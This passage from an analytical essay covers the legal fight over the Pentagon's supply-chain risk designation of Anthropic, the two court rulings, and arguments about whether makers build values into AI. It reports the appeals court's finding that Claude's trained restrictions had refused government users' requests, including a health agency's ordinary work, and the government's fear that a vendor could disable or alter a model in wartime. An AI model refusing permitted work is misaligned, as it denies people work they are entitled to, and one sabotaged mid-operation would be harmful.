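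Anthropic gave two kinds of reason, one about its product and one about values. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude could not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably, and that in domestic surveillance it might collect more about Americans than its user intended. On values, he accepted that the department makes military decisions but wrote that in a few cases AI can undermine democratic values, and that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He also argued that the law did not yet address what AI could do. For example, the government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life.

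A promise to keep to "lawful" uses limits the department less than it may seem, because the department writes some of the rules itself. Its directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not ban such weapons, and the department can revise it. Yet the natural remedy is for Congress to pass a stricter law. If vendors set the limits instead, these will vary with the company that wins the contract, and a later chief executive can drop them without consulting voters.

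These arguments give the department a good reason to buy from another company, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. But they do not by themselves justify punishing a company that declines to sell on the department's terms.

### Two designations and two rulings

On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, even outside defence work. The department then issued formal designations under two different laws. Anthropic had to challenge one in California and the other in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C.

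In California, Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions in March and ruled against them on 27 August. She found that they violated the First Amendment because they were retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She also found that the government had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand, and that the designation did not meet the requirements of the law authorizing it, which covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system.

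The government had relied on a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. The evidence did not support this. Anthropic cannot access a model once the department has installed it, and cannot see the department's prompts. To change anything, it has to supply a new model, which the department can test first. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin also noted that Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, to say "I think we are very close here", and that agencies were soon discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model.

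The appeals court had refused in April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court gave more weight to the department's needs during a war than to one company's financial losses. At the May hearing, described in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box". Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines".

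On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had ample support for seeing a risk. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The opinion also quotes the company's accounts of how its constitution gives Claude "identity, character, values, and personality". The order on slant encourages published statements of values, but Anthropic's became part of the case against the company.

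The two laws differ in ways that help explain the result. The law in the appeals case covers "any person", not only an adversary, including anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation to deny or disrupt its use. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law did not authorise the designation.

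The courts also read the same history differently. Katsas observed that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and was punished only when it refused the contract term, in a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Lin observed that Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a risk, and that the punishment came the day after Amodei criticised the department in public. Amodei had refused the term and criticised the department in the same statement, so the timing doesn't show which of the two led to the punishment. Michael's memo lists both the contract terms and the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as raising the risk. This suggests that both mattered, and makes it hard to accept that speech played no part.

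The majority's account of the restrictions is also incomplete. The best-documented refusals involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a health agency that was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The two limits in dispute with the department were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. The majority had a stronger case when it said that a customer may worry about values it did not choose and cannot fully inspect, but that worry applies to every developer that trains a model on human judgements.

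On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The full court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November. That day, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026) that it would, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation that the ruling upheld remains in effect.

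### What each side assumes about neutrality

The order on slant asks developers to make "neutral" tools by building in political even-handedness. This assumes that developers can build values into a model, contrary to the value-neutrality thesis. The companies that publish constitutions and test for slant share that assumption. If they disagree with the government, it is about which values to choose and who should check them.

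The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses" comes close to the users-alone claim. The department holds that the user decides what to do with a tool and that the maker should have no say beyond what the law gives it. This claim is about authority and the users-alone claim is about blame, but the two tend to go together, since it is harder to blame a supplier for a decision it could not influence. The department's security argument depends on rejecting the value-neutrality thesis, because a model without values could not carry Anthropic's moral judgements into a military operation. The department can hold both positions consistently, because it thinks makers do put values into models but should not do so in the models it buys.

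Anthropic rejects the value-neutrality thesis in its constitution and the users-alone claim in its contract terms. Its argument about reliability depends only on rejecting the users-alone claim, because a maker who thinks a model is a mere tool can still refuse to sell it for a job it does badly.

Neither side claims that the effects are unforeseeable, though the government came close when it called Claude unpredictable. Makers usually cite unpredictability to excuse an accident, but here the government cited it as a reason not to buy. It is an equally good reason to keep such a model out of autonomous weapons. Amodei warned in writing about reliability before the department turned to other suppliers. If one of those suppliers' models later picks the wrong target, the department will find it hard to say that nobody could have known. So will a supplier that agreed to all lawful uses without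 testing its model for use in autonomous weapons.
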